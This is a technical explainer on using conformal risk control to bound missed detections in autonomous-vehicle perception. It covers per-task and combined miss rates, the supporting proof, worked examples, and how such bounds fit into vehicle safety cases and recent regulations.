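# Keeping a missed-detection rate across several perception tasks in autonomous driving

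## How a perception task misses things, and how a threshold can bound the misses

An autonomous vehicle steers using a picture of its surroundings that software rebuilds many times a second from cameras, and often from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers call this work perception and divide it into tasks. One task finds vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, while others read traffic lights, mark lane lines, or mark the drivable surface. A task can fail to report something that is there, which is a miss, or report something that isn't, which is a false alarm. A false alarm may cause a needless slowdown, but missing a pedestrian can cause a collision. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal point out in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) that nothing at run time reveals a miss.

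Developers therefore want to establish a limit on missed detections before the vehicle drives. The limit is one piece of evidence in the safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The safety case must also state the conditions under which the limit holds. The vehicle's safety depends on the misses across all its perception tasks, but the available methods start from a single task.

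### What each task can miss

Developers have traditionally given each task its own neural network. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Pourpanah and colleagues, 2025) describes the move towards one network that serves several tasks, mostly to save onboard computing power. In one comparison it cites, three small networks for objects, drivable area and lane lines have 9.68 million parameters in total, while a single network for all three has 4.43 million. *AurigaNet* (Ghasemzadeh and Dehghani, 2026) is a recent example of the shared design. One encoder turns the camera image into a common set of features, and three separate output branches, or heads, use those features to find objects, drivable area and lanes.

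Sharing a network between tasks can change how much a task misses. In *RMT-PPAD*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving scenes. A network trained only for lane lines found 85.3% of the lane pixels, a plain shared network found 83.6%, and a shared network with an added module meant to keep the tasks from interfering found 84.1%. Vehicle detection hardly changed. The methods below use only the outputs, so they apply whether those come from one network or three. But retraining a shared encoder changes the scores of every head, so every threshold needs to be set again.

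In object detection, a miss is usually defined as a labelled object without a matching box. A detector draws a box around each object it reports and assigns it a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Evaluators pair each labelled object with at most one box and accept the pair if the two outlines overlap enough. Typically, the area they share must be at least half of the area they cover jointly, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). The number of misses depends on the pairing rules. Taylor and colleagues treat cars and trucks as one group because they don't consider confusing the two a safety miss, while a stricter evaluator would count a car detected as a truck as missed.

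The loss of a frame is then the share of its labelled objects that have no matching box, and the miss rate is the average loss over frames. Missing a lone pedestrian on an empty road gives a loss of 1, while missing one pedestrian in a crowd of twenty gives 0.05. The loss also has to be defined for frames with no labelled objects. If it is set to zero and these frames make up half the data, an overall miss rate of 10% allows a miss rate of 20% on the frames that do contain objects.

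In this scheme, a traffic light is an object like any other, so a light the system fails to detect is a miss. Detecting a red light but classifying it as green is a different error, which counts toward the miss rate only if the definition of a miss includes it.

In lane marking, the network gives every pixel a score for belonging to a lane line instead of drawing boxes, and a miss is a stretch of line whose pixels stay unmarked. The measured miss rate depends heavily on the width of the label. Earlier work on BDD100K trained networks on lane lines 8 pixels wide and tested them against lines 2 pixels wide, a mismatch that Wang and colleagues noticed and corrected. Their pixel counts for one frame imply that the same network output misses 3.4% of lane pixels against the narrow label and 6.6% against the wide one, so the choice of label determines whether it meets a 5% budget.

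Drivable area is also awkward because a formal miss, a patch of free road left unmarked, is harmless. The dangerous error is marking a kerb or a ditch as drivable. A safety bound for this task should probably limit the share of non-drivable surface that the network marks as road instead.

Some tasks have no natural definition of a miss. Depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel, so it can be inaccurate but can't leave anything out. One could count an estimate as a miss if it is off by more than, say, 10%, but the task has no list of candidate outputs, so these misses can't be reduced by discarding fewer candidates. Predicting where another car will be in three seconds has the same problem. Such tasks need bounds on the size of the error instead, and a combined miss rate has to either leave them out or rely on an artificial definition of a miss.

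### The threshold, and what a confidence score is worth

Detectors produce many more candidate boxes than are worth acting on, so a perception task discards any output whose confidence score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold keeps more candidates, which reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Wang and colleagues measured how the threshold affects lane-line detection on BDD100K. At a threshold of 0.90, their network found 84.7% of lane pixels, with an IoU of 56.8%. At 0.40, it found 89.4%, but IoU fell to 53.7%. Because IoU counts false pixels as well as missed ones, these figures imply roughly 49 false pixels for every 100 true lane pixels at 0.90 and roughly 66 at 0.40. The same network's drivable-area output did best at thresholds of 0.40 to 0.45 and clearly worse at 0.90, so a score of 0.90 evidently means different things in the two outputs.

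Calibrating the detector's scores does not fix this, because calibration describes only the boxes that the detector reports. In the standard sense of *calibrated*, which *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) illustrates, predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time. The usual measure for detectors, as *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, sorts detections into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of detections that are correct. An object that the detector never reported is not in any bin. Suppose a street has 100 pedestrians and a detector returns 50 boxes, each with a score of 0.9, of which 45 are correct. The detector is perfectly calibrated even though it missed 55 pedestrians.

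A real detector can miss more people even when its confidence scores remain well calibrated. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime images and tested them, unchanged, in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For one of them, YOLO11m, the average gap between confidence and correctness was 0.021 on clear days and 0.014 at night, so its calibration slightly improved. But its recall for people, the share of labelled people it found, fell from 0.55 to 0.36. The night images come from a different collection, so darkness may not be the whole cause, but whatever the cause, the calibration gap did not reflect the drop in recall. Other detectors in the study lost calibration as well as recall. The gap for DETR, which has a different design, went from 0.44 to 0.58.

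So the score does little more than rank candidates. Measuring how a threshold affects the miss rate requires counting misses on labelled frames.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control chooses a threshold by trying several on labelled frames. It keeps the highest one whose average loss, after a small correction, is within the error budget, meaning the largest miss rate allowed. The correction accounts for luck in the sample, which can make a threshold fitted to those frames look slightly better than it is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that the method keeps the expected loss on a new frame within the budget, whatever the network and however few the frames.

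The method needs a calibration set, which is a set of $n$ labelled frames that played no part in training. Write $L_i(\tau)$ for the loss of frame $i$ at threshold $\tau$. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum $B$; for a share of missed objects, $B = 1$. It must also never rise as the threshold is relaxed. For a budget $\alpha$, the rule is to take the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\tau) + \dots + L_n(\tau) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

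The extra $B$ in the numerator and the extra 1 in the denominator account for the new frame, whose loss is unknown. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) expresses this as a requirement that the calibration losses plus one loss of the largest possible size, $B$, total at most $(n+1)\alpha$.

The proof is short enough to give in full.

1. Pretend that someone has labelled the new frame too, so that all $n+1$ losses are known. Let $\tau^*$ be the highest threshold at which their plain average is at most $\alpha$. No one can compute $\tau^*$ in practice. It serves only in the argument.
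2. The value of $\tau^*$ depends on which $n+1$ frames are in the pile and not on their order. If the order carries no information, the new frame is equally likely to be any frame in the pile. Its expected loss at $\tau^*$ therefore equals the average loss of the pile, which is at most $\alpha$ by construction.
3. The real rule puts $B$ in place of the unknown loss. Since the true loss cannot exceed $B$, any threshold that passes the real test would also have passed the imaginary one. The threshold that the rule selects, $\hat\tau$, is therefore never higher than $\tau^*$.
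4. Relaxing a threshold never raises the loss. The new frame's loss at $\hat\tau$ is thus no greater than its loss at $\tau^*$, and its expected value is at most $\alpha$.

These steps don't depend on the quality of the detector, but a poor detector ends up with a very low threshold and many false alarms.

Step 2 relies on exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed collection. Frames from a moving car often aren't, because neighbouring video frames are almost copies of each other, and because conditions can change between calibration and use, as when all the calibration frames date from summer and the new one comes from January.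 Near-copies also make tests of the method unreliable when they are split between the calibration and test halves of the data, so Taylor and colleagues kept such groups of frames together.

Step 4 requires a loss that never increases as the threshold falls. Missed lane pixels meet this condition because a lower threshold only adds marked pixels. Missed objects meet it if evaluators match boxes in order of score, because existing matches then stay the same when lower-scoring boxes are added. Many familiar quality measures do not meet it. In the lane experiment above, IoU rose from 55.8% at a threshold of 0.95 to 56.8% at 0.90, then fell to 53.7% at 0.40, so this rule cannot bound one minus IoU. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that violate the condition and have expected values arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the budget. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each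 threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any lower one, but this makes the rule much more cautious if the original loss varies widely.

The theorem also requires the most permissive setting to keep the loss of every frame within the budget. For lane pixels, a threshold of zero meets this condition because it marks the whole image. A detector fails this condition if it never proposes some objects at any threshold.

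### A worked example

If the loss is the share of pedestrians missed, its maximum is $B = 1$. With $n = 1{,}000$ labelled frames and a budget of $\alpha = 0.10$, the calibration losses may total at most $0.10 \times 1{,}001 - 1 = 99.1$, an average of 0.0991.

Suppose the losses add up to 128 at a threshold of 0.40, 99.6 at 0.30 and 98.8 at 0.29. A threshold of 0.40 is plainly too strict. At 0.30, the average loss is 0.0996, which would pass if we checked only the average, but the rule uses $(99.6 + 1)/1{,}001$, which is 0.1005, so 0.30 fails. At 0.29, the same formula gives 0.0997, which passes. If no threshold between 0.29 and 0.30 passes, the vehicle runs at 0.29.

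With a thousand frames the correction is tiny. It grows as the calibration set shrinks:

| Calibration frames | Highest average loss allowed at a 10% budget | Smallest budget the rule can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.0910 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.0991 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.0999 | 0.01% |

The last column is the worst-case term, $B/(n+1)$. It remains even if the detector misses nothing in the calibration set, so no threshold can bring the left side of the rule below it. To certify a miss rate of one in ten thousand, a developer needs at least 9,999 labelled frames with no misses among them.

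The standard rule leaves little room for improvement. For independent frames and losses without problematic jumps, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, which here is 0.098. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* offers a rule that is never worse than the standard one, but in a case like this the gain can be at most 0.002.

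### What the guarantee promises

Two experiments, each on a single task, agree with the theorem. In the original test, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a network that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a budget of 0.10 for the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate on held-out images was 0.0987. Taylor and colleagues applied the rule to driving, using an unmodified object detector on DAWN, a collection of about a thousand real traffic images in bad weather. With a budget of 0.20 and a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the share of objects missed in held-out images was between 0.188 and 0.194.

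The miss rate in the polyp test also varied across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits were over the budget. Part of the excess is noise from testing on only 781 images, but part is real, because an unlucky calibration set yields a threshold that is too strict. Small samples make the problem worse. When Taylor and colleagues calibrated on 300 everyday photographs and tested on 300 others, one of the confidence losses they tried was 0.047, against a budget of 0.02.

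None of this contradicts the theorem, which is an expectation guarantee: it bounds the average miss rate over all possible calibration sets and new frames. But a manufacturer draws one calibration set, fixes one threshold and installs it in every car, so it wants to know that this particular threshold is sound. A high-probability guarantee comes closer, because it keeps the true miss rate within the budget for all but a small, stated share of calibration sets, say 5%.

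The difference can be calculated exactly when the loss is all or nothing, as in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), a paper from outside driving in which the system either raises an alarm for an image or fails to. With 999 independent calibration images, a budget of 0.10 and no tied scores, a formula in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the true miss rate a standard deviation of about 0.0095 across calibration sets. The rate is above 0.10 for nearly half of all calibration sets and above roughly 0.116 for one in twenty. To keep it within 0.10 for 95% of calibration sets, the developer has to run the same rule with a budget of about 0.085.

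For graded losses, such as the share of objects missed, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the usual method, risk-controlling prediction sets. The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the true miss rate at each threshold, then uses that bound instead of the corrected average to choose the threshold. This stronger guarantee requires a lower threshold and a stronger assumption. The textbook's high-probability results need frames that are independent and come from a single source, not just exchangeable frames.

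*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) applied the standard rule to object detection with a loss that can rise as the threshold is relaxed, and the measured loss exceeded the target in about 48% of random splits. This percentage is weak evidence that the rule failed, because a rule that narrowly meets its target on average will still exceed it in nearly half of all splits, as the polyp test suggests. The theoretical counterexamples are a better reason not to use the rule with such losses.

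Even a high-probability guarantee concerns an average over frames. Suppose that a tenth of all frames show night scenes, and that the detector misses 55% of pedestrians at night and 5% by day. The overall miss rate is exactly 10%, which is within the budget, but the car is unfit to drive at night. The per-frame rate also does not apply to a run of frames. If a task has a 10% chance of an all-or-nothing miss in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of no miss in ten frames is about 35%. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses once may well stay missed for as long as it matters, and a per-frame average cannot show how often that happens.

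Without further assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee a miss rate for each individual frame, given what the camera sees in it. The textbook explains why this is so when inputs vary continuously, as images do. Developers can instead get a guarantee for each of a few large groups of frames that they define in advance, such as night, rain or long distance. These groups are operating conditions, the situations in which the system must work, and each needs its own calibration frames.

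## Why a safety case needs a bound on all tasks together

Regulators approve whole vehicles. The legal limit on risk covers everything the vehicle does, and the developer has to work out what that limit means for perception.

### What the rules require

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers present the evidence in a safety case. In March, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than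 on pass/fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The forum voted on two texts, a global technical regulation and a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The UN regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object. UN News had expected a wait of about a month.

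The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. It names missed detection as one source of hazard and lists what the vehicle must detect and respond to, including pedestrians, cyclists, lost cargo, road works, emergency vehicles, signs and road markings. A footnote gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation for the whole vehicle, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. A March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made large-series approval of automated valet parking possible but did not change these criteria.

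Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that US federal standards still largely presume a human driver, and that the regulator, NHTSA, judges automated vehicles through investigations and recalls. NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary national programme to evaluate and oversee these vehicles in June 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

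### From vehicle risk to a target for perception

Engineers use a chain of standards to turn such a limit into something they can test. The central one, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken. Patel and Jung (2026) summarise its terms in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, and a validation target is a value used to argue that the vehicle meets that criterion. Developers can then derive performance targets for single elements, such as a limit on how often a sensor reports an object that isn't there.

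Testing the vehicle as a whole is rarely enough. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes fewer than $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A thousand cars running day and night would take more than three years, and a change to the software could put the result in doubt. This difficulty has led to interest in targets for components, which take far less driving to check.

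The other standards give little guidance on how to set those targets. ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers learned components that meet their safety requirements for only some inputs. According to Patel and Jung, it requires developers to identify that limitation and report it to whoever builds the surrounding system. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no numerical pass mark.

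*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a published safety case template that gives two sample claims but no argument connecting them. The claims are that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them.

Their own method supplies that argument for one perception component. It starts from a limit on the probability that a random frame of driving ends in a crash caused by the component's errors. The developer spends this limit like a budget. Each kind of crash receives a share, with some left over for kinds that the hazard analysis overlooked. The kinds do not overlap, so their probabilities simply add. For each kind, the risk is a product of three numbers:

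- how often the dangerous situation arises
- how likely the component is to make a dangerous series of errors in it
- how likely those errors are to end in a crash.

The developer then splits the second number by conditions that make perception harder and expresses it in terms of an error rate per frame, which the developer can measure on labelled data.

In the case study, a vehicle travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. Its detector processes lidar data at 10 frames a second. From physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, braking would have to be interrupted for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, to cause a collision. The vehicle's tracker loses a car only after nine missed frames in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 missed frames during an approach of at most 55 frames. Salay and colleagues obtained the first four bounds below on KITTI,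 a collection of German daytime driving scenes. The last is a conversion at 36,000 frames per hour.

| Quantity | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Detector misses the car ahead in one frame, ordinary scene | 6.7% |
| The same, crowded scene | 11.0% |
| At least 14 misses in one approach, all scenes | 0.01% |
| Crash of this kind, per frame of driving | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Crash of this kind, per hour of driving | 0.008 |

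Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the risk in this calculation, although the detector missed cars in a slightly smaller share of frames there (4.5%, against 5.2% elsewhere). The study had only 67 crowded frames, so the margin for sampling error more than doubled the miss rate used for them.

For a vehicle with several tasks, the main weakness of this argument is that the bound for one component depends on an assumption, near the top, that every other component works as designed. A developer could write one such case for the pedestrian detector and another for the traffic-light detector, assuming in each that the other detector never fails. Both cases could be sound while the vehicle exceeds its limit. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a more recent assurance case that links evidence about a perception component to the safety of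 the vehicle, but it also covers only one component.

Guidance on the EU rule from the Commission's Joint Research Centre combines the remaining risks from all scenarios into one global figure and compares it with one threshold. It also warns that adding remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because they tend to arise in rare conditions. This need not conflict with the additive budget of Salay and colleagues. A sum of crash probabilities is a valid upper limit on the chance of any crash only if each probability already includes the rare conditions, and an error rate from ordinary test data may not include them.

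The guidance allows a manufacturer to split the overall criterion into parts when failures are sufficiently independent and cause harm only if they all happen at once. Two sensors used to detect the same pedestrian meet these conditions. If each misses the pedestrian in one approach in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both miss the pedestrian in one approach in a million. Separate perception tasks don't meet the conditions, because a traffic-light detector cannot make up for a missed pedestrian. A failure in either task can cause harm, so their failure rates add up.

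A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows how the miss rate for one task can leave out a failure in another. A test car operated by Uber hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) quotes from a crash report that matches this case. The software classified the pedestrian as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and its predictions of her path varied. A count of missed obstacles would have included no miss, while a count of missed pedestrians would have included one under all three labels. The error in predicting her path would not appear in any miss rate.

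### Why separate promises do not add up

Suppose that pedestrian detection, traffic-light detection and lane-marking detection each miss something in 10% of frames. These rates alone imply only that the any-miss rate, the probability that at least one task misses something in a frame, is between 10% and 30%. It is 10% if all three fail in the same frames, perhaps because heavy rain affects every camera image. It is 30% if they never fail together, for instance if pedestrians are hard to see at night and lane lines are hard to see on worn roads. If the failures are independent, it is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1%.

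The any-miss rate is only one way to combine tasks. For example, a frame might contain 10 road users, 2 traffic lights and 8 stretches of lane line. If the system misses 2 road users and 1 traffic light but finds every stretch of lane line, the task losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.

- The any-miss rate counts this frame as a failure, so its value is 1.
- The expected worst task loss is the average over frames of the largest task loss, here 0.5.
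- The pooled miss rate divides all misses by everything the tasks should have reported, here 3 out of 20, or 0.15, and averages the result over frames.
- The weighted miss rate averages the task losses with weights fixed in advance. With equal weights, this frame contributes 0.23.

The same output therefore scores anything from 0.15 to 1. A budget of 10% means little until the developer states which rate it limits.

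The expected worst task loss has a simple relation to the separate miss rates. Write $L_k$ for the loss of task $k$ in a random frame, with $K$ tasks in all. Then

$$\max_k \mathbb{E}[L_k] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_k L_k\Big] \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[L_k].$$

The proof starts with a single frame. Each task's loss is at most the largest loss in that frame, which is at most the sum of the losses because losses are never negative. Averaging over frames preserves both inequalities. The first inequality holds for every task, including the one with the highest miss rate.

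The left side is exact when the same task is the worst in every frame, and the right side is exact when no two tasks miss something in the same frame. For all-or-nothing losses, the middle term is the any-miss rate, and the formula gives the 10% to 30% range above.

With graded losses, the any-miss rate can be high even when the miss rate is low. A detector that misses one of twenty pedestrians in every frame has a miss rate of 5% and an any-miss rate of 100%. A developer who wants to limit the any-miss rate has to count from the start how many frames contain a miss.

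The pooled miss rate can exceed the average rate of every task, because the number of objects changes from frame to frame. Suppose that in half of the frames, one task has 50 objects and misses 10, while a second task has one object and detects it. In the other half, the numbers are reversed. Each task has a loss of 20% in half of the frames and zero in the rest, so each averages 10%. But the pooled loss is 10 out of 51 in every frame, or 19.6%. In general, two tasks can alternate between having nearly all the objects and missing a share $2\alpha$ of them, and having few objects and missing none. The pooled rate is then close to $2\alpha$, even though each task's average stays within $\alpha$.

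The pooled loss of a frame is an average of the task losses, weighted by how many objects each task has in that frame. It therefore never exceeds the worst task loss, and by the inequality above, its expected value is at most $K\alpha$. But the weighted miss rate uses the same weights in every frame, so if every task stays within $\alpha$, it does too, for any choice of weights.

A pooled or weighted limit can hide a task that has failed completely. If every frame has 19 vehicles and one traffic light, a system that finds all the vehicles and none of the lights has a pooled miss rate of 5%. Pooling lane pixels with road users makes this worse. In a frame with 5,000 lane pixels and 10 road users, missing every road user adds only 0.2 percentage points to the pooled rate. A weighted limit of 10% over three equally weighted tasks allows one of them a miss rate of 30% if the other two miss nothing.

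| Combined rate | Its highest value if every task's miss rate is at most $\alpha$ | Highest miss rate of one task if the combined rate is at most $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any-miss, all-or-nothing losses | $K\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Any-miss, graded losses | no useful limit | $\alpha$ |
| Expected worst task loss | $K\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Pooled | $K\alpha$ | no useful limit |
| Weighted, with weight $w_k$ on task $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha / w_k$ |

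(No rate can exceed 100%, whatever the formula gives.)

If all the limits are set to the same number, an any-miss limit is therefore stricter than separate limits on the tasks, and a weighted limit is looser. A pooled limit is neither stricter nor looser, because it can be exceeded when every separate limit is met, and met when a separate limit is badly exceeded.

For a safety case, the any-miss rate and the expected worst task loss look like the better choices, because a limit on either also holds for each task. But a limit on the any-miss rate becomes hard to meet in busy scenes. If a system misses each object independently with a probability of 1%, it misses at least one object in 26% of frames with 30 objects. Most of those misses may be distant parked cars, which none of these four rates distinguishes from a pedestrian in the vehicle's path.

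### How far research budgets are from safety targets

Research on these methods typically sets error limits between 2% and 20% per frame. Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed their polyp network to miss 10%, and Taylor and colleagues allowed 20% for objects in bad weather. Neither group derived its number from an acceptable crash rate. Patel and Jung explore a 10% limit on wrong detections rather than missed ones, and state that it does not define a performance target. They write that a real limit should be derived in the vehicle-level safety argument.

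Such budgets are far above the EU's indicative figure because they limit missed frames rather than deaths. A task that fails in 10% of frames, at 10 frames a second, fails 3,600 times an hour, while the vehicle may cause at most $10^{-7}$ deaths an hour. Most missed frames do no harm, since the object is far away or the detector finds it a tenth of a second later. Dangerous situations arise only occasionally, and not every crash kills someone.

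The bound of $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ per frame from Salay and colleagues converts to roughly 0.008 crashes per hour, or about one every 126 hours of driving. It is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts every series of 14 misses as a crash. Even so, it covers only one kind of crash and one task, and it is about 80,000 times the EU figure for deaths.

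Running the same calculation backwards gives the miss rate that a crash limit allows. The case study implies about 80 approaches to a stopped car per hour. If this kind of crash alone may occur $10^{-7}$ times an hour, counting every crash as a death, the detector may fail in about one approach in 800 million. If misses in successive frames are independent, a miss rate of roughly 3% per frame is enough, because 14 misses would have to coincide by chance. But if a car that the detector misses once stays missed for the whole approach, the miss rate has to be about one in 800 million. Under the rule in the previous section, certifying that rate would take some 800 million labelled frames with no misses.

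So a 2% budget might be sufficient or too large by a factor of more than ten million, depending on how long misses last. Salay and colleagues doubt that misses are independent from frame to frame for cars that look unusual, which a detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped car in ten thousand in every frame, that alone would double the crash bound in their study.

The vehicle's risk limit also has to cover other tasks, planning errors and hardware faults. Suppose detecting stopped cars is allotted a tenth of it. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the permitted miss rate falls only from about 3.2% to 2.6% per frame, because the risk changes roughly with the fourteenth power of that rate. If misses last across frames, the permitted rate falls tenfold.

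## The case for calibrating each task separately

The simplest way to limit misses across several tasks is to apply conformal risk control to each task separately. The pedestrian detector and the traffic-light detector, for example, each have their own loss, risk limit, calibration frames and threshold. Engineers then have to combine the results in the safety case.

### What separate calibration offers

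A carmaker might write its own pedestrian detector and buy its traffic-light detector from a supplier. With separate bounds, the contract can specify a miss rate, and the supplier can check it without access to the rest of the system. Labelling also costs less, because calibrating the traffic-light detector requires only frames with labelled traffic lights, whereas measuring a combined miss rate requires frames labelled for every task.

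Separate figures also help engineers trace a fault. Taylor and colleagues, for example, reproduced a published method that calibrates a detector's confidence threshold, box margins and class labels. Their thresholds and class labels were close to the published results, but their box margins were smaller in all four runs. This difference led them to the code that rescales boxes, which had probably misplaced the boxes in the original experiments. The overall error rate would not have revealed the problem, because it was within about 0.01 of the published rate in every run.

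If the supplier delivers a new traffic-light detector, only its threshold has to be set again. This advantage is lost if the tasks share an encoder that has to be retrained.

Finally, calibrating each task separately prevents strong performance on one task from masking weak performance on another. In *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) count 701,507 cars but only 3,023 motorcycles in BDD100K, out of about 850,000 objects in six classes. A detector that missed every motorcycle would raise the overall share of missed objects by less than 0.4 percentage points. They therefore calibrate each class separately, which they note also allows a different error limit for each class. The same reasoning applies to tasks. A poor traffic-light detector has to meet its own limit on missed detections, and its engineers will see if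 it needs a very low threshold to do so.

### Calibrating one detector

Taylor and colleagues ran an unmodified detector, YOLOv8x, once on each frame and kept every box with a score of at least 0.001. They removed boxes that largely duplicated a higher-scoring one. Then they took the remaining boxes in descending order of score and paired them with labelled objects by the usual IoU rule.

One run per frame is enough to test every threshold. Duplicate removal and pairing both go in order of score, so discarding low-scoring boxes afterwards gives the same result as running the detector at a higher threshold. Suppose a frame has four labelled objects, and only three have matching boxes, with scores of 0.92, 0.40 and 0.03. The frame's loss is 0.75 at a threshold of 0.5, 0.50 at 0.1 and 0.25 at 0.01. No threshold brings the loss to zero, because the fourth object has no matching box.

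The rule described earlier then uses these losses to choose the threshold. The important decision is what to include in the loss, and some published guarantees for detectors don't cover missed objects at all.

### Guarantees that leave out missed objects

Early work on detectors calibrated the size of the boxes. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) looked for railway signals in 3,414 frames of video filmed from the driver's viewpoint on French trains. They fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3 and added a margin around each remaining box, large enough to meet a 10% error limit. They tried this with two kinds of guarantee.

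One kind of guarantee covers only detected signals, meaning those with a matching box. Calibration leaves out the rest and sets a margin large enough for 90% of the detected signals to lie wholly inside their enlarged boxes. The second kind covers all signals. A frame's loss is the share of its labelled signals that do not lie wholly inside the enlarged boxes, so a signal far from any box adds to the loss.

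The detectors ranked differently on the two kinds of measure. In the table, average precision summarises a detector's accuracy over all thresholds, and stretch is the average factor by which the boxes' sides grow.

| Detector | Average precision | Stretch, detected signals only | Stretch, all signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.23 | 1.35 | unattainable |
| DETR | 0.29 | 1.81 | unattainable |
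| DiffusionDet | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 |

YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins for detected signals because the few boxes it reported were accurate. It did worst when the evaluation included every signal, detected or not. A carmaker comparing suppliers by the guarantee for detected objects could therefore choose the detector that misses the most.

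Even the loss for all signals is not quite a miss rate, because it has no matching step and counts a signal as covered if another signal's box stretches over it. At a stretch factor of 13, a box 20 pixels wide grows to about 260 pixels, a fifth of the width of these images. A pedestrian inside the enlarged box of a parked car has not been detected in any useful sense. The data may also make the detectors look better than they are, because Andéol and colleagues used a pretrained detector to pick the frames. If that detector missed the only signal in a frame, the frame had little chance of being included.

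Timans and colleagues brought box margins to driving data, including BDD100K and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Driving involves many classes, and they calibrated the margins for each one. This creates a difficulty, because a detector that mistakes a truck for a car would apply the wrong margin. Their method therefore has two steps:

1. It replaces the predicted class with a set of classes, calibrated to contain the true one for 99% of the objects in each class.
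2. It gives each side of the box an interval, using the widest margin of any class in the set. The target for this step is 90%.

Together, the steps should succeed for at least 89% of detected objects. On BDD100K, the intervals met the 90% target in each of the six classes. Fixed-width margins covered large objects much less often than small ones, and margins that adapt to each object reduced the imbalance. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the simplest version covered 88% of boxes with intervals averaging 55 pixels. An uncalibrated ensemble of five networks covered 21% with intervals of 12 pixels.

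Timans and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover undetected objects. In the clear-weather tests by Mahin and colleagues, for example, one detector found 55% of the people. If calibrated intervals covered 90% of those, the guarantee would hold even though only about half of all the people would be inside an interval. Such intervals help a car decide how much room to leave around a pedestrian it has detected, but they provide no evidence about how many pedestrians it misses.

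### Calibrating the threshold itself

Calibrating the threshold takes missed objects into account. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025), a follow-up to the railway study, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues calibrated the threshold before the margins and class sets. Taylor and colleagues adopted that step for driving. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) describes the same approach for lung scans, with a target of finding 90% of nodules per scan.

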